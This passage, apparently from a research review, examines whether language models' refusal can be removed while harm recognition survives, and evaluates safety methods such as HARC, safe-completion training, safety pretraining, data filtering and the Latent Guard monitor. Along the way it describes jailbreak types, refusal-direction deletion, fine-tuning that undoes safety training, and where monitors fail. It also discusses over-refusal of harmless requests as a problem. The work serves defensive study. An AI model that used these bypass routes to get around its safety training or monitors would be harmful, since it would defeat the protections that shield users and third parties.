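| Retrain the model to comply | Only refusals fall | Only refusals fall, and the harm signal remains | Judgement may shift as well | Refusals fall mainly for wording like that in the training examples |

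Removing refusal is the experiment researchers have relied on most. It can count for or against the broad moral content account, but it can't distinguish between the other three accounts, because they all predict the same result. Removing harm recognition is far more informative, because each of the four accounts predicts a different result.

Real models are unlikely to fit these predictions exactly. A model might refuse most harmful requests because of a harm signal and a few harmless ones because of alarming words. Models might also work differently from one another, as the contrast between Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3 suggests.

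It helps to write the predictions down before running the experiment. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that names pictures but has no stage for handling speech sounds. They predicted that the disturbed model would struggle with the same pictures as patients with aphasia, except for errors based on sound. Six of the eight response categories matched the patients, and the other two were the sound-based ones. If every category had matched, or none had, their explanation would have failed.

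### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive experiment would compare several versions of each model:

- the original instruct model
- a version without refusal
- a version without harm recognition
- versions with random directions deleted, matched for the size of the disturbance
- the base model

The researchers would estimate the directions from all four combinations of harmful or harmless requests that were refused or answered. Before scoring any explanations, they would check that each change worked as intended. The version without refusal should comply in fluent text, and the version without harm recognition should do badly when asked which requests are harmful. Reblitz-Richardson's erasure of the judgement direction would have failed this check.

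The questions should cover familiar harms, harmful requests in innocent wording, harmless requests in alarming wording, and new cases that the models can't have read about. For example, the researchers could invent a mineral that clears cloudy water and is safe to drink, except for people who take a common blood-pressure pill. They would then ask the model what would happen if someone added it to a village well. In a matched version, the pill went off the market decades ago. A model that can reason about harm should identify the danger only in the first version, but a model that relies on memorised text about wells might call both dangerous.

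The models would answer in free text, stating who would be hurt, how, how badly, and what would change the verdict. The original model will probably answer, since nobody is asking for help with anything harmful. Some versions may decline anyway, and the researchers should count those refusals separately from wrong answers, because declining to explain a harm doesn't show ignorance of it.

Graders would score each explanation against a list of points written in advance, without knowing which model produced it. Someone should first remove apologies and stock refusal phrases, because they would identify the original model and could mislead an automated grader, as they misled WildGuard. Harmful and harmless cases need separate scores so that a model that has only become more approving doesn't appear to have lost its judgement.

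Each model would also answer equally difficult questions with no moral content, to show whether a deletion damaged reasoning in general. A larger drop on the harm questions wouldn't be enough by itself, because scores on two tests rarely change by exactly the same amount. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* reports a dissociation only when the gap between a patient's two scores is larger than expected from healthy people's scores. Here, the versions with random deletions would provide that baseline.

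Comparison with the base model helps show where any remaining ability to reason about harm came from. If the original model explains harm better than the base model but the version without refusal does not, the deletion probably undid something that later training had added. If all three do equally well, the ability may come from pretraining. However, recent base models were trained on many assistant transcripts, so they can't show how well a model would explain harm without any influence from safety training.

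### How many questions it would need

Suppose that the original model explains 75% of the cases adequately and the researchers want to detect a fall to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which means that they would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. If the two versions answer different sets of questions, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

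where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.70, this is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,250 questions per version. Reblitz-Richardson's main test had 48, though both versions of each model answered the same ones.

Using the same questions twice is more efficient, because some are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and those differences cancel out. What matters then is D, the share of questions whose result changes in either direction:

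n = 7.84 × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05².

| Questions whose result changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22.5% | 17.5% | about 1,250 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | about 620 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |

In the first row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so asking both versions the same questions doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. Two versions of one model should agree much more often than that, and a few hundred questions may be enough. A pilot study could estimate D.

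Three of the four accounts predict that removing refusal leaves judgement intact. Failing to detect a fall isn't enough to support that prediction, because the margin of error must also be small enough to rule out a fall of 5 points. If the true overall score stays the same but 10% of individual results change, this also takes about 310 questions. Showing that judgement fell by 5 points more than general reasoning takes about 620 questions of each kind, because chance affects both scores.

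These numbers apply to a single model, and adding questions wouldn't show whether other models give similar results. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a simulation in which a damaged network could become worse at naming either animals or artefacts, depending on the patterns it had learned from. Training data might also reverse a result in a language model, so the researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with models from several developers.

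## What separability implies for safety training

If someone can delete a model's refusal and leave much of its moral judgement intact, it is tempting to call safety training shallow. Reblitz-Richardson does so in the preprint's first sentence. But the word has at least four meanings:

- Easy to remove: a cheap change to the weights stops the model from refusing and leaves most of its other abilities working.
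- Concentrated in the first words: the training mainly changes how an answer begins, so a harmful answer that gets past its opening will probably continue.
- Responsive to a narrow cue: refusal depends on one feature of a request, such as harm or an alarming word, and on little else that the model represents about right and wrong.
- Not based on reasons: the model doesn't refuse because of whatever makes the request worth refusing.

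Safety training could be shallow in any one of these ways and not in the others.

### Which meanings the evidence supports

The evidence most directly supports the claim that refusal is easy to remove from many open models, though not equally easy in all of them. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, one deletion stopped Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 from refusing any of the harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues needed at most a few hundred training examples to make models comply. But Llama 3.1 still refused nearly half of harmful requests after the deletion, and the results of two studies conflict on whether a single deletion works on GPT-OSS.

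The evidence about a reply's first words comes largely from attacks in which someone writes the opening of an answer and lets the model continue. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. This fits ordinary chat models, which have to commit early, but it fits reasoning models less well because they can decide to refuse at any point in their written reasoning.

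The evidence that refusal depends on a narrow cue varies by model. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on harm and little else in the moral subspace, while refusal in Llama 3.1 depends on much broader moral content. The cue can also be cruder than harm. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that made the aim a little plainer. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often o3 behaved this way.

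Refusal-removal experiments are the least informative about why a model refuses. Deleting the refusal direction would stop a model from declining to help poison a well, whether it declined because people would die or because it saw the word "poison". Other experiments are more informative, but their results conflict. Agents' unwritten judgements had little influence on which actions they chose, whereas written verdicts and arguments often changed what models did.

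A model that refuses in response to a narrow cue can still be refusing for a reason. Harm is one moral consideration among several, but it is often the best reason to refuse. Someone who won't help poison a well because people would die has a narrow but good reason, even if they never consider the owner's property rights. The worrying refusals are triggered by cues narrower than harm, such as the word "kill" in a request to explain how to kill the lights.

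Reblitz-Richardson connects two of the meanings by arguing that refusal is easy to remove because it depends on so little. This explains why moral judgement might survive the deletion, but not why refusal fails. The deletion acts on the signal that refusal produces, regardless of what contributed to it. In OLMo-3, many attention heads contribute to that signal, yet one deletion stopped the refusals. A refusal that took every moral consideration into account could be just as easy to delete if its signal lay along a single direction.

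### Who is in a position to remove refusal

Even if refusal is easy to remove by editing a model, the model may still refuse reliably for people who can't edit it. Most users of commercial models can only type prompts, so the useful measure for them is how often a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which changes the model's weights without giving customers access to them. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning even on harmless instructions can weaken a model's safety training. How easily safety training can be removed therefore matters for these services too, although the company can screen the data and test the resulting model.

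The seat-belt reply fails completely for openly released models. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and publish the result, and the developer can't take the original back.

Separability may also matter to people who only write prompts, because a prompt can exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues looked for this gap in prompts that had already got past refusal. In one of the last layers of Llama 3.1, three kinds of attack left different traces:

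| Type of attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Role-play best fits the idea of a gap, since the model registered harm and complied anyway. Rewording is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so a high reading in this layer can't be enough to produce a refusal. This result also doesn't fit easily with Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

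The last column contains Chua and colleagues' main finding. They calculated new harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of models' answers, and found a harm signal there even when it had been missing after the prompt. A model can apparently fail to detect harm in a request and then detect it in its own answer. They think the signal comes too late, after the prompt has committed the model to complying.

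The phrase "registers harm" may be slightly too strong here. The harm direction came from comparing harmful answers with ordinary ones, which also differ in subject. When a model is halfway through explaining a crime, its activations would probably reflect the topic of crime whether or not it represented the text as harmful.

### Tying refusal to the harm signal

Chua and colleagues designed a training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), to close the gap. For each request, they measure how closely the activations at the end of the request point along the harm direction, and how closely the activations just before the reply point along the refusal direction. Both measures are cosines, written p_harm and p_ref. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

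L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target level. If m is 0.5 and a role-play prompt gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 (all invented numbers), the first term is zero and the second is 0.4. Training then pushes the refusal signal up and leaves the harm signal alone. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

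A matching pair of penalties applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case harm becomes apparent only there. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The penalty's formula does less than its name implies. It adds two separate terms, and neither requires refusal to respond to the harm signal, so a model could satisfy both by learning to raise each signal on the same training examples. The harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained. But showing that the harm signal now drives refusal would require steering that signal and checking whether the trained model refuses more readily than the original does.

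HARC worked well against most of the attacks in the main test:

| Measure | Llama 3.1, original → HARC | Qwen2.5, original → HARC |
|---|---|---|
| Success of automated rewording | 47.0% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 14.0% |
| Success of persuasion | 65.5% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 4.0% |
| Success of fictional framing | 24.5% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 1.0% |
| Success of requests hidden in code | 35.0% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 34.0% |
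| Average attack success | 43.0% → 9.2% | 63.2% → 13.3% |
| Harmless *XSTest* prompts refused | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% |

Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Three of the attacks almost stopped working, but the success rate of the fourth, which hides requests in code, fell by less than a fifth. Those requests had produced little harm signal to begin with, and HARC only strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, so model size may help.

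Further refusal training produced much of the improvement even without the coupling. Training the same models on the same requests with ordinary example refusals reduced average attack success to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, but those models also refused 23.9% and 33.9% of harmless *XSTest* prompts. HARC's clearest advantage is therefore that it made models safer without making them refuse harmless requests. Some of that advantage may come from the term that protects harmless answers, which the ordinary training lacked.

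Chua and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who edit a model's weights, but they tested fine-tuning and found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC. They attribute this to HARC changing only a small part of the model's activations, which preserves the model's general abilities but makes the change easier to reverse than a broader one. HARC can narrow the gap that prompts exploit, but it offers little protection to a model whose weights are public.

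### Judging the answer instead of the request

If harm sometimes becomes apparent only in the answer, developers could train models on the safety of their answers. OpenAI's safe-completion training does this by rewarding answers for being both helpful and safe, regardless of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal behaviour from whether a user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model can therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse someone who announces an intention to hurt people.

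Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared one pair of experimental models that differed only in safety training and another pair of commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The commercial pair is more realistic, but those models also differ in many ways besides safety training.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent but left it about the same on malicious ones, with a slight decline on those about illegal activity. GPT-5's larger gain may be partly due to its greater ability.

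Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. In this experiment, safe-completion training mainly improved helpfulness and left safety roughly unchanged.

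Unsafe answers also seem to have become less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these results come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own method.

Safe-completion training probably makes models use more of what they represent about harm. Refusal training only requires a model to decide whether to decline, but to give a useful and safe answer about car theft, a model has to distinguish general facts from details that would help a thief. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a model could learn to leave out certain kinds of detail without representing why they are dangerous.

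It is unclear whether a model that answers harmful requests but omits dangerous detail would keep that caution after its refusal direction is deleted. Researchers count such answers as acceptances when they look for the direction, so deleting it might leave much of the caution in place. Outside researchers can't check this in GPT-5 because its weights are private.

### Training on principles and reasons

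Another approach is to teach a model why it should refuse. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3, a model that can see the safety policy writes the example answers. The model being trained sees the requests and answers without the policy, so it has to learn to recall and apply the relevant parts.

In Yuan and colleagues' example of a refusal by o3, the model identifies the request as help with a dangerous device, concludes that the policy forbids it, and declines. A model trained to refuse because of a rule might behave well when the policy is clear but have little basis for deciding cases the policy doesn't cover. Explaining the harm, for example that a poisoned well would kill the people who drink from it, gives the model a reason it could apply to new cases.

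Constitutional AI had a model criticise its own answers against written principles. Later experiments on rationales are encouraging, because models trained on reasoning about safety refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusals alone. But those experiments don't show that the models refused because of the reasons they had learned.

A model that bases its refusals on reasons can be misled by bad ones. Arguments inserted into GPT-OSS's reasoning led it to comply with about half of the harmful requests in a small test. Reblitz-Richardson points out that a decision made through explicit reasoning is easier to audit than an automatic one, but that an adversary can influence it with arguments. Some reasoning models also produce bad arguments without an adversary, by assuming without evidence that a user means well. Training a model to base refusals on reasons therefore has to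 include practice in rejecting unsupported claims, but a model that rejects too many will refuse people whose claims are true.

### Safety content in pretraining

Safety training normally comes after pretraining, when the model has already absorbed a lot of harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text. They scored web pages for harmfulness and rewrote the harmful ones to add context. For example, they turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles.

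Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that the model could learn to predict when such content was coming. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure can avoid continuations that make the tag likely. This uses the model's recognition of harm to guide its behaviour without relying on refusal.

With all these changes, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, but its refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. It had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models.

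Safety training during pretraining could in principle make refusal and knowledge of harm less separable, because a model would learn about lynching and why it was wrong from the same text. But a low attack success rate doesn't show this, because a model that learned to refuse during pretraining could still rely on a single, easily deleted direction in its activations to do so.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

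Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. This is the only approach here that directly addresses the removal of refusal. If a model never learned how to make a poison, removing its refusal won't teach it how. But much of the knowledge needed to cause a harm is also needed to recognise it. To explain why a well is dangerous, a model has to represent that a certain substance in the water would kill people, and a poisoner could use the same fact.

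Li and colleagues studied this problem in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they controlled all the text given to the model. A text could go from drug to effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", or from effect to drug, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". They counted a text as harmful only if it went from a dangerous effect to a drug, because an attacker could use it to choose a drug. A text that went from drug to effect could be an ordinary warning about side effects.

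They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world. They then attacked the models in two ways, by supplying the opening of an answer and by training them further on harmless material.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Harmful answers when given an opening | Harmful answers after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text that runs from a dangerous effect to a drug | 30.6% | 43.2% |
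| Rewrite that text with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove all text about dangerous effects | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Remove the same text as in the first row and add regular safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first row shows that filtering out harmful instructions wasn't enough, because the models still learned that drug B causes heart failure and could work backwards to name a drug that causes it. Removing everything about dangerous effects prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Such a model would be unable to answer a patient who asked whether drug B was bad for the heart.

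This is the clearest evidence that filtering can damage reasoning about harm, but filtering may do less damage in practice. In MedSafetyWorld, the same short fact is useful to both a patient and a poisoner. A detailed laboratory procedure, however, adds little to a real explanation of why a disease kills people, so developers could remove the procedure and keep the explanation. Li and colleagues mention recent work that filters for specific dangers such as biological weapons. To measure the damage from such filtering, researchers would need to test whether filtered models can still explain the dangers and recognise them in unfamiliar requests, as well as whether they do well on general tests.

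The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. After every hundred words or so of pretraining text, they insert a label from a small safety classifier, marking the passage as safe or as unsafe in a specific way. They follow an unsafe label with a marker that ends the text. The trained model writes similar labels as it answers, and should stop when it labels its own words unsafe. In MedSafetyWorld, this model also scored 75.0% on safe questions, so the labels didn't make it lose useful knowledge.

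A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way on ordinary web text resisted attacks on its prompts better than Maini and colleagues' model did. The two models had different training data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

This method fits the evidence on agents better than HARC does, because a model's written verdict influenced its actions much more than its unwritten judgement did. But the labels contain no explanation, and a model trained on them will probably inherit the classifier's mistakes.

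### Monitors that read the harm signal

A developer can read a model's harm signal and decide what to do, instead of trying to make the model act on it. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, from the model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It averages a new request's harm score over all the layers and classifies the request as harmful if the average is positive. It requires no second model and can classify the request before the reply begins.

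They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests. The tests used requests that each chat model had handled wrongly, so Llama Guard's scores also vary from column to column. The first figure in each cell is Latent Guard's accuracy and the second is Llama Guard's:

| Type of request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
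| Jailbreak with a nonsense suffix | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak with a role-playing template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless request that the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful request that the model answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

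Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest advantage was on persuasion, where Llama Guard missed almost all the requests, though Latent Guard still missed more than half of them in Llama 2. Latent Guard did much worse on role-playing templates in Qwen2. Every request in the bottom row was harmful, so random guessing would score 50%, and the Qwen2 version scored only slightly higher.

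Latent Guard also performed poorly on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught 34.0% and 31.7% of unsafe examples, while Llama Guard caught 47.2% with fewer false alarms. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of safe examples. Because a monitor can achieve a high detection rate by flagging too much, the Llama 2 version's strong results on OpenAI's moderation examples should be read with caution. For those, Zhao and colleagues report only how many unsafe examples it caught.

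These failures probably come more from the narrow set of 200 requests used to build the monitor than from a lack of harm information in the models. Adding a few dozen relevant cases greatly improved the weaker versions on the moderation examples. Developers would therefore need examples of every kind of harm they want the monitor to detect, and would have to keep adding new ones.

Separability is useful for monitoring. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply, the harm score hardly changed, so Latent Guard could still detect harmful requests that the models no longer refused. A company could use it to check models that its customers have fine-tuned. It wouldn't help with openly released models, because anyone who runs an altered copy can also switch it off.

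Chua and colleagues' results suggest also reading the harm signal during the answer, to catch requests that seem harmless at first. Requests hidden in code would still be hard to catch, because their harm signal was weak both before and during the answer.

### Whether refusal should be harder to separate

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that developers could deepen safety training by making refusal depend on the moral content that judgement already uses. Llama 3.1's refusal depends on broad moral content, and one deletion only halved its refusals but also made it worse at answering moral questions. Broader refusal may therefore be harder to remove, but removing it may do more damage to judgement.

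The evidence for this trade-off comes from three models. The model with the broadest refusal would have been the hardest to alter one time in three even if breadth and ease of removal were unrelated. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit the trade-off neatly, since its refusal seems to depend on more than harm, yet one deletion removed it completely. The deletion also changed only one layer in each model, so Llama may have kept refusing through other layers for reasons unrelated to moral content. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

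Making refusal harder to remove is useful when the weights are public. But even if the trade-off is real, damaging the model's judgement protects nobody, because a model that can no longer tell whether poisoning a well is wrong may be just as good at helping someone do it. The damage would mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to remove refusal, such as those who want a model to translate court rulings about violent crimes. Removing refusal would discourage misuse only if it also damaged abilities that attackers want. That may already happen in reasoning models, which usually got worse at mathematics and science after researchers removed their refusal.

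Broader refusal could have drawbacks in unaltered models too. Breaking a promise to phone a friend is arguably wrong, but that is no reason to refuse a request for help with the apology. A model that refused whenever its moral judgement was unfavourable would probably turn down many requests like this.

Closer coupling could also weaken monitors. HARC makes the harm and refusal directions more alike in the layers it trains, so deleting the refusal direction there removes more of the harm signal too. Developers most need a monitor when refusal fails, but one that depended on those layers might fail at the same time.

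The best choice therefore depends on who has access to the weights. A company that keeps its weights private has little reason to worry that someone will delete refusal from the model, and can tie refusal to the harm signal, train on the safety of answers and run a monitor alongside the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on any of these once someone alters the model, so it has more reason to filter narrowly defined dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data and to look for kinds of refusal that are harder to remove. Researchers could test whether refusal is harder to remove when it depends on more moral content by training several versions of one base model that differ only in that respect, then trying to remove refusal from each.
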